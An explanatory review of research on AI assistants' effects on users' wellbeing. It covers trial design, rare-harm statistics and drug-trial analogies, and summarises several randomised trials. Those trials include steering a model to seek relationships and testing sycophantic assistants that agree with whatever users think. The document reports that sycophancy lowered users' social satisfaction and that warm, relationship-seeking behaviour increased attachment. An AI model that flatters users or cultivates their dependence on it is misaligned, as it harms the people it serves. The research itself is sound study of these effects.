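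This helps only with uses that testers can imagine, however much a developer spends. Gabriel and colleagues accept that some failures will remain unknown until after release, so they also want developers to monitor real use, log accidents and be able to withdraw parts of a system. Attachment to office software is now foreseeable, since emotional use of general-purpose systems is already common, and a developer that doesn't test for it is saving money. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on chatbots and mental illness, asks companies to assess mental-health risks before release and watch for them afterwards, whether or not they intend a model for clinical use.

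Assistants also behave differently with different people. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that most tests assume a "universal" user, but models infer things about users from what they write and adjust to them. In research they cite, models refused dangerous requests more or less often depending on the user's perceived identity, and responded more toxically to African American English than to Standard American English. A user's mood, or a habit of treating the assistant as a friend, may also change its replies. Ten such characteristics with two values each would make 1,024 kinds of user. If the assistant has a memory, its replies also come to depend on months of earlier conversations with each person, which testers cannot have before release.

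Researchers can still test an assistant in a trial. Psychotherapists adapt to every patient, yet researchers test their way of working in randomised trials that compare patients who receive psychotherapy with patients who don't. But opposite effects can cancel out in the average. If an assistant makes lonely people 0.2 SD lonelier and everyone else 0.2 SD less lonely, and the two groups are equally large, the average effect is zero.

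Finding such differences requires many participants. A trial needs about 800 people for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.2 SD, but about 3,100 for the same chance of detecting a 0.2 SD difference between the effects on two equally large groups. That sample size is for testing a single characteristic, which the researchers have to choose in advance.

### Findings that go out of date

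Orben and Matias (2025), in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, examine why science struggles to keep up with digital products. In a University of Cambridge article about their work, Matias says that products change daily or weekly, and that a study's findings may be obsolete before the study is finished. He adds that even the company's own staff may not fully understand the product at any one time.

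If a study takes three months to recruit participants, a year to follow them, and six months for analysis and review, its results appear after 21 months. A developer that replaces its model every three months will have done so seven times by then.

Whether a finding stays useful after an assistant is updated depends on what the researchers varied. If a study shows only that one version made people lonelier, the result is of little use once that version is replaced. A finding that people become reluctant to leave an assistant that claims to miss them stays useful for longer, because testers can check whether the current version makes such claims. This is a strong argument for studying behaviours instead of products.

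Findings about behaviours also become outdated, though more slowly. "I missed you" may affect people more when an assistant has a warm voice and remembers conversations from months ago, and less once people are used to hearing it. Researchers will therefore have to repeat even good experiments from time to time.

The long-term effects of the newest model cannot be known, however much a developer spends, because nobody can have used a three-month-old model for a year. A developer could pay for short tests of each new version, or pay to keep an old version running for the participants of a long study, but the long study would then measure the effects of a product that nobody else was using.

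### Harms that are severe but rare

If an assistant causes a psychiatric crisis in 1 user in 10,000, a trial with 2,000 participants has only about an 18% chance of including at least one case. This is because the chance that none of them has a crisis is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 2,000 times, or about 0.82. To have a 95% chance of including at least one case, the trial would need about 30,000 people.

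Drug-safety specialists estimate how large a risk a study could have missed by using the rule of three, which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. If none of *n* people experiences a harm, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is about 3 divided by *n*. So if none of 2,000 people experiences the harm, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 667. Among the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week, a risk that high would mean 1.8 million people harmed, and a risk of 1 in 10,000 would mean 120,000.

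Seeing one case would settle little, because people who have never used an assistant have psychiatric crises too. Researchers need to show that the rate is higher among users. Suppose it is 1 in 10,000 without the assistant and 2 in 10,000 with it. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% standard for false positives, and the 0.84 from asking for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The result is about 235,000 people per group, or 470,000 altogether. Researchers would expect about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other.

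| Rate of the harm | Chance that 2,000 people include a case | People needed for a 95% chance of a case | People per group needed to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost 100% | 300 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 86% | 3,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 18% | 30,000 | 235,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 300,000 | 2.35 million |

These figures apply only if the trial lasts long enough for the harm to happen. If each person's risk is 1 in 10,000 over a year, spread evenly across the year, a four-week trial of 2,000 people has only about a 1.5% chance of including a case.

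Researchers can run smaller trials by recruiting people at higher risk. If the harm affects 1 in 100 of them, a trial needs 2,300 people per group, but there are limits on exposing vulnerable people to a suspected danger. Researchers can also measure a more common warning sign, such as failed attempts to cut down on use, but someone must first show that it predicts the harm, which also requires many people.

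With enough money, an organisation could in principle run a trial large enough to detect rare harms, but few organisations other than a company with a popular product could recruit 470,000 people for one. Giving a new assistant to 235,000 of them would also effectively be releasing it.

### How far the comparison with drugs holds

The trials that drug companies must run before selling a medicine are an obvious model for testing assistants, but they can miss rare harms. According to a guideline from ICH, the body through which drug regulators agree on common standards, 300 to 600 patients are usually enough to observe delayed side effects that affect 0.5% to 5% of patients. The guideline also asks for about 100 patients to take the drug for at least a year. By the rule of three, seeing no cases among 600 patients rules out risks above about 0.5%, while seeing none among 100 rules out only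 risks above about 3%. Trials of this size would nearly always miss a harm that affects 1 patient in 10,000.

*A Data-Driven Reference Standard for Adverse Drug Reaction (RS-ADR) Signal Assessment* points to a growing number of studies reporting serious drug reactions that late-stage trials had missed. Trials can miss reactions because ordinary patients have other illnesses, take other medicines and take drugs irregularly, because doctors prescribe drugs for unapproved purposes, and because some reactions come late. Most of these problems have close counterparts in the use of AI assistants. For example, confiding in an assistant meant for office work resembles taking a drug for an unapproved purpose. As in medicine, it is sensible to use trials before release to find common, early harms, and to keep watching for the rest afterwards. By that standard, assistant trials of three to twelve weeks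 are short.

A general-purpose assistant also differs from a tablet because it has no fixed composition and no stated purpose or dose. A tablet's composition is the same in every packet and from year to year, so evidence about it accumulates. Researchers can use its stated purpose and dose to decide whom to recruit and what benefit to weigh against the risk.

Monitoring after release is also harder for assistants than for drugs. A patient who develops a rash can tell a doctor which tablets they took, but someone who has gradually stopped seeing friends may have no event to report and no reason to suspect the assistant.

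Medical AI is an intermediate case. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (Bürger, Besouw and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework in which developers of AI medical devices run randomised trials around launch and surveillance studies afterwards, because clinical practice and patients keep changing. This is closer to what assistants need, but a medical device, unlike an assistant, has a defined clinical job.

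### What research on social media adds

Social media reached billions of people before researchers understood its effects, and they still disagree about whether and how such technologies harm people. Orben and Matias begin with the case of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2017. A London coroner's inquest attributed her death to "depression and the negative effects of online content".

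Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*, argue that weak methods have made social media's harms hard to assess. Most studies of adolescents looked only at correlations, and many relied on young people's own estimates of their screen time. Low mood probably also leads to more use of social media, so a correlation doesn't show which came first. Mansfield and colleagues think the evidence is too weak for drastic policies, and cite a US National Academies report that concluded the literature did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level.

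Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, argue in effect that even randomised trials can make a real effect look small. Two of their reasons concern connections between users. In a US experiment on Facebook, a message about voting produced 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it and another 280,000 through their friends, so counting only the direct effect would have missed most of the total. People who leave a platform also still live among people who use it, which reduces any difference between the groups in a trial.

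These two problems are smaller for assistants, because one person's conversation doesn't normally change what another person's assistant writes, but they still exist. If a man stops phoning his brother because he has an AI companion to talk to, the brother may become lonelier, and a trial that collects data only from users won't detect this.

The other two reasons concern time, and both apply fully to assistants. One is hysteresis, which means that removing a cause does not reverse its effect. People who give up the language app Duolingo for a week keep nearly everything they have learned, so a week's break doesn't show how much the app taught them. In an experiment on X, researchers detected an effect when people switched from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one, but none when people switched the other way.

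The last reason is that an assistant's effects can lead people to use it more, and this feedback can make short studies misleading. Smoking relieves a smoker's tension, which leads to more smoking, and a smoker who stops for two weeks becomes irritable. Researchers running a two-week study could therefore conclude that cigarettes reduce irritability. Likewise, someone who loses access to an assistant they love for two weeks will probably feel worse, whether the assistant had been good or bad for them over the previous two years.

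Researchers can avoid this problem by giving an assistant to people who have never had one, but such people are becoming rare. Between about half and two thirds of American adults already use chatbots, depending on the survey, and those who don't probably differ from those who do. In the UK, four in five teenagers use generative AI, according to a study by the regulator Ofcom that Mansfield and colleagues cite. A company testing a new assistant before release will therefore mostly recruit people whom earlier assistants may already have changed.

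Assistants are easier to study than social media in some ways. A chat log contains every word the assistant wrote to a person, if the company or the user will share it, while screen time data reveals little about what a person saw. Researchers can also build their own chat service on an existing model and change one behaviour at a time. To run experiments on X, independent researchers had to rearrange people's feeds with a browser add-on.

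Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend testing specific features that a platform could realistically change, and Mansfield and colleagues criticise vague questions about the effect of "screen-time" on "mental health". Two decades of work on social media therefore support studying particular behaviours, as does the problem of updates.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in 1980. Genus and Stirling quote his account in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. When a technology is new, people can still control it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do know, control has become "costly and slow". According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, this happens because people and institutions adjust their behaviour around the technology, and groups with an interest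 in keeping it resist change.

Some of the early ignorance is avoidable. Orben and Matias describe a cycle in which technology companies underfund safety research and leave it to independent scientists, who lack money and data. Good evidence then arrives too late for governments to regulate, which gives the companies even less reason to fund it. More money and access to data would shorten this ignorance but could not end it before release.

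The second half of the dilemma applies to assistants even though they are technically easier to change than a motorway. A developer can change the behaviour of every copy within days, but doing so can hurt users who have become attached to the assistant, as Luka's withdrawal of Replika features showed. If a feature does create dependence, the longer a company takes to find out, the more people it will hurt by removing the feature.

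Collingridge still thought some control was possible. The remedies that Genus and Stirling list include keeping options open, preferring technologies that tolerate mistakes, and making decisions that are easy to correct. For an assistant, this favours launching without claims of affection and adding them first for a small, randomly chosen group. If the claims turn out to do harm, the company will have few attachments to break. Launching with them for everyone would give the company a much larger sample, but it would also leave far more attachments to break if the claims did harm.

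## What have trials lasting weeks found?

Since 2025, several research teams have run randomised trials in which people talk to an assistant repeatedly for up to a month, or talk to it once and report back weeks later. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed of these trials. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The trial tested how people are affected when an assistant behaves more like a friend.

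### A measured dose of friendliness

The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults who matched the census on age, gender and race. Participants talked to an assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers set the assistant's relationship-seeking behaviour at one of five strengths, chosen at random. They also randomly assigned half the participants to discuss emotional and personal topics and the other half to debate UK policy. A random half had an assistant that received summaries of their earlier conversations, and the rest had one with no memory. In a separate study, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions again roughly a month later.

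Relationship-seeking behaviour included jokes, displays of emotion, claims to have lived through things, and signs of personal interest in the user. The team controlled its strength by changing numbers inside the model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of calculation before it chooses the next word. The team collected about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. It used them to train a steering vector, a list of numbers that makes the friendlier reply more likely when researchers add it to the activations and less likely when they subtract it. At one middle layer of the model, the activations *h* became

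*h*′ = *h* + *λv*

where *v* is the steering vector and *λ* is the dose. The doses were −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0 the model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, behaved as usual. At 1 it was at its warmest, and at −1 it was cold and formal.

Written instructions to be friendly would have been simpler than steering the model, but users can undo them by asking for a different style. When the team simulated such requests, models with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25. In a calibration study, 297 people found the assistant steadily more relationship-seeking as the steering grew stronger, and no less coherent.

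Higher doses made the model more sycophantic as well as friendlier, with its sycophancy score on standard tests rising from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. The trial used a narrower range of doses, but participants with a warmer assistant probably also had a more sycophantic one. The trial's results therefore describe the combined effect of warmth and sycophancy.

### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure a person gets from something, from wanting, the drive to have more of it. The two usually go together, but a smoker can want the next cigarette as much as ever while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues looked for a similar split between liking and wanting in people's use of an AI assistant. After each conversation, participants rated how engaging and likeable the assistant was on scales from 0 to 100. Every Friday, they rated how much they agreed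 that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. Kirk and colleagues call this feeling separation distress.

In the first session, people rated relationship-seeking assistants (the two positive doses) 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones (the two negative doses). By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because people came to find the relationship-seeking assistants less engaging and the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging. They found the two kinds equally helpful throughout.

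Separation distress rose by about 2 points a week for everyone, and somewhat faster with relationship-seeking assistants. Averaged over the month, it was 6 points higher with those assistants. Participants who had used them also rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no detectable effect on this intention a month later.

Participants felt less understood by the assistant as the weeks passed, and the decline was faster with relationship-seeking assistants. The paper acknowledges that excitement also fades and attachment also grows in many good marriages, but it argues that people in a deepening relationship should feel better understood. On average, people with a warm assistant still felt about 10 points more understood than people with a cold one.

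The evidence that participants' wanting grew is weaker than the evidence that their liking faded. Most of the rise in separation distress came in the last week, when the conversations were ending for good, so the question no longer meant what it had on earlier Fridays. Participants could also be sad that something pleasant was ending without craving it. And because the researchers fixed the number of sessions, participants couldn't show that they wanted more by coming back more often.

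Liking, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a relationship-seeking dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1, perhaps because strong displays of emotion from a machine put people off. The team also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Relationship-seeking rose by almost a point a year on a 10-point scale, and the median 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.28. Current products may be fairly close to the dose that produces the most attachment, although a trial with only five doses cannot locate the peak exactly. A developer that tested several versions on users and kept the one they liked best would probably end up near that dose.

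### The choice to say goodbye

To test attachment, the team also told participants at the end of the study that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to their assistant or finish straight away. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Still, 44% chose to do it. Their separation distress averaged 66 out of 100, compared with 36 for those who left without saying goodbye.

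Some of the participants who said goodbye were probably just being polite, as people often are to computers. The single-session study gives a rough idea of how many. The odds of a goodbye were 2.02 times as high after a month as after one session. The paper describes participants as "twice as likely" to say goodbye, but doubling the odds does not double the probability. If 44% said goodbye after a month, about 28% did after a single session, so well over half of the goodbyes might have happened without a month of contact.

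Goodbyes were most common with moderately relationship-seeking assistants, but they were also fairly common with the coldest one. The average difference between warm and cold assistants was too small to detect. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest assistant, 16% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other assistants. Saying goodbye may therefore be a poor sign of attachment when the assistant is unfriendly.

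### The number needed to harm

Because averages can hide a minority who react badly, the team estimated whether each person's liking and wanting of the assistant rose or fell over the month. Both rose for 45% of participants and both fell for 18%. For another 14%, liking rose while wanting fell. For the remaining 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the team treats as a signal that dependency is forming.

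This pattern was more common with relationship-seeking assistants. The number needed to harm was 23, meaning that for every 23 people exposed to these assistants, one extra person showed the pattern.

The calculation uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A rate of about 21% with relationship-avoiding assistants fits the published figures and gives odds of 0.21 ÷ 0.79, or 0.266. Multiplying by the paper's odds ratio of 1.28 gives odds of 0.340, which convert back to a probability of 0.340 ÷ 1.340, or 25.4%. The difference is 4.4 percentage points, or about 1 in 23.

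Companion products usually combine a warm manner with personal conversation. When the team compared people who had personal conversations with a warm assistant to people who discussed politics with a cold one, the odds ratio was 1.70 and the number needed to harm fell to 11.

"Harm" is a strong word for what the team counted, because the classification uses only the direction of change, not its size. A person who became slightly sadder on Fridays and slightly more bored could be in the same group as someone who was becoming dependent on the assistant. The comparison also favours cold assistants, because people tended to like them more over time, which kept those users out of the dependency group however their wanting changed.

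The figure of 23 is also uncertain. The team's one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, gave a *p*-value of 0.025. That corresponds to a 95% confidence interval from almost no effect to an odds ratio of about 1.6, which would mean a number needed to harm of about 11. The evidence for the combined effect of warmth and emotional topics is stronger (*p* = 0.002).

### Health and beliefs after a month

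Participants completed questionnaires on mood, anxiety, loneliness and social contact before and after the month, and the team combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 SD, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04 SD, 95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but small average effects over four weeks. People felt a little better immediately after talking to a warm assistant than to a cold one, but this benefit shrank over the month.

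The topic of conversation did matter slightly. People who discussed emotional topics finished with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than people who discussed politics. This could mean that talking to an AI about feelings did harm, or that debating politics with one did some good. Everyone in the main trial used an assistant, so the team compared each group with people who had discussed the same topic once, in the single-session study. The politics group finished 0.09 SD better than its comparison group, and the emotional group finished about the same. (The interval printed for the 0.09 runs from 0.08 to 0.25, so one of these numbers is probably a mistake.) The paper suggests that people who discussed emotional topics missed a benefit they could have had from other conversations, rather than being directly harmed.

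That suggestion depends on a comparison that was not randomised. The team recruited both samples from the same pool, but people who agree to a month of daily sessions may differ from people who agree to a single session. The month-long group also had a month of paid tasks and regular contact with researchers, which might have done them good. The doubling of the odds of a goodbye has the same weakness. The comparisons of warm with cold assistants and of emotional with political topics do not, because the team assigned participants to those conditions at random.

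People's beliefs about AI changed more than their health did. Relationship-seeking assistants shifted people's ratings about 14 points toward "friend" on a 100-point scale from "tool" to "friend", although most people still rated the assistant closer to a tool. These assistants also raised ratings of how conscious AI seems by 11 points and of whether it actually is conscious by 5 points. A single session had no detectable effect on the belief that AI actually is conscious.

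Participants noticed when the assistant had a memory, but this did not affect how much they liked the assistant, their separation distress or their health. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Tailored to you*, from a five-day trial at Google DeepMind. They asked 992 people to discuss relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day with one of three assistants. One remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire about the user, and the third knew nothing about them. Feelings of closeness changed mainly with repeated use rather than with personalisation, though personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information. Because all participants were asked to complete five sessions, the effect of repeated use comes from a before-and-after comparison, not from random assignment.

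### Voice, topics and time spent

Fang and colleagues, at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice, with text and free choice as the controls. Everybody used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether using it is better than not using it. Loneliness and socialising with other people both fell very slightly across the whole sample, but the researchers point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

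The differences between the randomised groups were small. People who used either voice finished slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who typed. People given personal topics finished slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who chose their own. The largest of these effects was that of the engaging voice on dependence, which people rated from 1 to 5 (coefficient −0.11).

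These estimates adjust for how long people used ChatGPT, which makes them harder to interpret. Voice led people to use it for longer, about 6 minutes a day compared with 4 for text, so the adjustment removes part of voice's effect. The advantage of voice shrank or disappeared in heavier users.

The trial's more worrying finding was that people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day finished lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. But the researchers set only a minimum amount of time, and participants' daily averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. Someone whose relationship broke down in the second week might talk to ChatGPT more and also become lonelier, and adjusting for loneliness at the start would not correct for that. To measure the effect of time, researchers would have to assign people different amounts of it,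 such as five or thirty minutes a day.

### Replika compared with word games

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to talk to the chatbot Replika or play *New York Times* word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and 155 finished. The games made a good comparison because they also involve words, a phone or computer, and something new each day.

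There was no detectable difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or reported effects on relationships with family and friends. After one and two weeks, people in the Replika group felt a greater need for company, support or someone to talk to. The paper interprets this as a greater desire to connect with other people, but the questions did not specify whose company. This difference had disappeared by day 21.

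Four weeks after the trial, the researchers asked 130 of the participants whether they had kept using Replika or playing word games. Only 22% of the Replika group had, compared with 62% of the word-game group. This is some of the best evidence that being given a companion app does not get most people hooked. It is weaker evidence about people who seek one out, and word games are a demanding comparison because they are quite habit-forming.

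Within the Replika group, people who saw the chatbot as more human-like reported larger, mostly positive effects on their social lives. This is only a correlation, since the researchers did not control how human-like the chatbot seemed, and they found no similar correlation with scores on the social health questionnaire. People who like a chatbot may simply be more likely to say it helped them.

Guingrich and Graziano also describe two studies with mixed results. In one from 2021, 118 people had seven short conversations with an older chatbot, Mitsuku, over three weeks and liked it less as time went on. In a five-week study with 149 people, those encouraged to use chatbots for social and emotional purposes became more attached to them but not more dependent.

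### Assistants that always agree

The Kirk trial did not separate friendliness from agreement. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, varied agreement but kept the instructions on tone the same. They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to no assistant or to one of three that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The sycophantic assistant supported whatever the user thought, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one questioned the user's reasoning.

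Participants who were given an assistant had twelve conversations with it about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering or had done something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that an assistant that automatically agreed could do harm.

People given the sycophantic assistant were less satisfied with their interactions with other people than those given the neutral one, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 (a difference of 0.20 SD). They did not spend less time with others. They also became almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the assistant as to close friends and family. The gap between their willingness to turn to each was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a 7-point scale. Sycophancy had no detectable effect on intellectual humility or on how well people felt others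 understood them.

Ibrahim and colleagues think participants compared the people in their lives with the assistant. Friends may seem less satisfying when software appears to understand the user almost as well, with no effort on the user's part. Participants in the neutral group felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the assistant, by 0.56 points, but the difference was only 0.13 in the sycophantic group. The researchers randomised the assistant's agreement, not the feeling of being understood, so this explanation is less secure than the effect. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, though preregistered, so another team should repeat the result before anyone relies on it.

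The group with no assistant completed only the first and last surveys, while everyone else also answered questions each week. The main findings therefore compare one assistant with another. They show that an assistant's agreement with people can make them less satisfied with their social lives, but they don't show that simply using an assistant does.

Earlier experiments on sycophancy covered a single conversation. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) is one example. According to Ibrahim and colleagues' summary, it found that people who talked to a sycophantic AI became less willing to consider their own part in a conflict.

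In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a sycophantic assistant, compared with a neutral one, did not make users blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. They say earlier work used ordinary or challenging assistants for comparison. If Cheng's comparison assistant challenged users, that may explain some of the effect Cheng found. The two teams also asked different questions, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

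People tend to choose assistants that agree with them when they can. In another of the team's experiments, 500 people had a short conversation with each kind of assistant, without labels, and 55% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, not that its advice was more useful.

### A chatbot or another student

*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) compared talking to a chatbot with texting another person. For two weeks, 296 students in their first semester of university texted a randomly chosen first-year student, talked to a supportive chatbot, or kept a brief journal. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than writing one sentence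 a day in the journal.

A chatbot can make someone feel less lonely after each conversation and still leave them just as lonely two weeks later. De Freitas and three co-authors, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), found that people felt less lonely after talking to a companion chatbot than before, on average over a week of daily use. In another of their experiments, talking to a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger did. Both experiments measured loneliness immediately after the conversation. De Freitas wrote in a later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), that the relief returned each day but did not build up. Li similarly told 404 Media that people do feel better if researchers ask them right after an interaction.

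De Freitas also points out that the paired students had briefly met in person first, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Judging by the Kirk trial, where memory had little effect, the meeting matters more. Paired students could also see each other again in person, so the trial probably measured the value of a possible new friend as well as the value of the texts. The result is a fair guide to what a lonely student should do, but the trial is a poor test of whether people write better messages than chatbots.

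### Following an assistant's advice

Assistants may also affect people's lives through the advice they give. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 UK adults. Each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, and about 95% returned two to three weeks later to answer questions again. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. The trial shows how a single conversation affects people a few weeks later, but it did not test the effects of using an assistant for weeks.

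At the follow-up, 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. GPT-4o also gave advice in conversations about hobbies, and 60% of the people in those conversations said they had followed it. People were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as low-stakes advice. Giving the assistant personal information about the user raised the share who reported following advice from 74% to 78%.

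People can follow advice often without overrelying on it, since the advice may be good. The researchers estimated that only 0.09% of the assistant's messages were potentially harmful, and a filter stopped these from reaching anyone. The trial therefore shows that people act on an assistant's advice, but not whether they would notice bad advice. It also relies on participants' own reports of what they did.

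Talking about a problem left people feeling slightly worse immediately afterwards than talking about a hobby, by 0.09 on the study's combined well-being score. The difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Symptoms of depression or anxiety clearly worsened for 6% to 8% of people in each group. People who followed the advice reported better well-being than people who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Those who followed it may have been more motivated to begin with.

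### Why the results seem to conflict

Several of the apparent conflicts arise because the trials used different comparison groups. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week trial of a well-being app called Flourish, is an apparent exception to the general lack of benefit. Its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *An RCT on AI and mental health* (2025), says that researchers gave 486 US students either the app or a place on a waiting list. De Freitas summarises a six-week trial of a wellness companion, apparently this one, which found better well-being and less loneliness among the students who had it. As *AI for Proactive Mental Health* explains, Flourish combines a chatbot with well-being exercises, rewards and weekly reports, so the benefit could have come from any of these, or from the students' expectation that the app would help. A benefit over a waiting list is consistent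 with the findings that Sam did no better than a journal and that both did worse than a new friend.

The table shows how much the main trials differed in what participants had to do and what was compared. The last column gives an estimate of the smallest difference between groups that each trial had an 80% chance of detecting, based only on group sizes. Some of the trials also adjusted for participants' starting scores, which makes smaller effects detectable.

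| Trial | What participants did | Main comparison | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 5–10 minutes each weekday for 4 weeks | Warm or cold assistant | 0.15 SD |
| Fang and colleagues | At least 5 minutes a day for 4 weeks | Voice or text | 0.22 SD |
| Guingrich and Graziano | At least 10 minutes a day for 3 weeks | Replika or word games | 0.45 SD |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 12 conversations in 3 weeks | Sycophantic or neutral assistant | 0.21 SD |
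| Li and colleagues | Daily messages for 2 weeks | Chatbot, student or journal | 0.40 SD |
| Luettgau and colleagues | One 20-minute conversation | Personal problem or hobby | 0.19 SD |

A finding of no effect is weaker evidence when it comes from a small trial. The Replika trial was small enough that it would usually have missed an effect as large as the 0.20 SD drop in social satisfaction caused by sycophancy. The Kirk trial was large enough to detect an effect of that size easily, but only as a difference between warm and cold assistants. If both kinds made people lonelier by the same amount, the trial would have found no effect.

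Personal topics had slightly worse results than other topics in three trials, for loneliness in the Fang trial, emotional health in the Kirk trial, and immediate well-being in the advice trial. Thinking about a problem may lower people's mood whether or not they discuss it with an AI. The Fang and Kirk trials, which both lasted a month, appear to disagree about dependence. Personal topics lowered it in the Fang trial, while emotional topics raised reliance by 9 points out of 100 in the Kirk trial. But the two trials measured different things. The Fang measure was about needing the chatbot and being upset without it. The Kirk measure was partly about whether people had used the assistant's information or advice that week, and a conversation about a personal problem produces more usable advice than a debate about policy.

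Attachment grew in the Kirk trial, yet most of the Replika group stopped using Replika. This may be because the Kirk trial measured feelings and intentions about future use, while Guingrich and Graziano asked what people had done. People can be sad when something ends, and even say they would like more of it, without making the effort to get it.

People felt less understood by the assistant as the weeks passed in the Kirk trial, but slightly more understood in the sycophancy trial, even when the assistant was neutral. This conflict remains unexplained, but the trials used different models, topics and questions, and any of these could be responsible.

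All these trials are also limited in what they can show about heavy users, because none assigned participants more than about 20 minutes of use a day. The month-long trials assigned five or ten. In an interview study that De Freitas cites, some Replika users talked to their companions for hours at a time, every day.

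## What do real-world records show that trials cannot?

In most trials, researchers asked people to use an assistant for a few minutes a day over a few weeks. Outside trials, some people choose to talk to one for hours a day, for years. Records of ordinary use include these people. But nobody assigned users' habits at random, so heavy and light users may have differed before they started using an assistant.

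| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys repeated with the same people | Which change tends to come first | Whether something else caused both changes |
| Chat logs | What people and assistants write, and how often | What happens outside the conversation |
| Sudden product changes | How users react to a change they did not choose | Whether the product was good for them before |
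| Audits | How a product replies in a set situation | How the replies affect long-term users |
| Case reports | What can happen to one person | How often it happens |

### A year with Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions*, one of the longest studies of companion users, surveyed 1,182 Americans who had used Character.AI for more than a month, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Both surveys measured how large a part chatbots played in people's daily lives, how much people used them for companionship, and how much people confided in them.

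People who were heavily involved at the start tended to stay involved. They also tended to use the chatbots more for companionship a year later, whatever their main reason for using them had been. Among the 331 people still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

In the second survey, people who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time in person had lower well-being. Both links were weak. Being one standard deviation (SD) more involved was associated with 0.17 SD less time in person, and one SD more time in person was associated with about 0.15 SD higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives 0.025 SD, so involvement with chatbots, by reducing time in person, could explain only a tiny part of the differences in well-being between users.

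The researchers interpret the result as displacement, meaning that chatbots take up time people would have spent with each other. But they asked about in-person time only in the second survey, so they couldn't check whether it had fallen. Someone who turned to a chatbot because her friends had moved away would give the same answers.

Involvement at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later, once the researchers accounted for starting well-being and current involvement. They also estimated people's involvement between the surveys, and the more weight they gave to the first survey, the weaker the link between this estimate and low well-being. Heavy use may lower well-being only while it lasts, or people may turn to chatbots when they are unhappy.

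### People who quit and people who disappear

Of the 439 people who returned, 108 had stopped using chatbots, and the researchers scored their involvement as zero. Leaving them out would have limited the study to people who kept using chatbots. But including them makes chatbot use look worse if they quit because they had met someone and were happy, and better if they quit because the app made them miserable. The results were similar without the 108, so this choice probably matters little.

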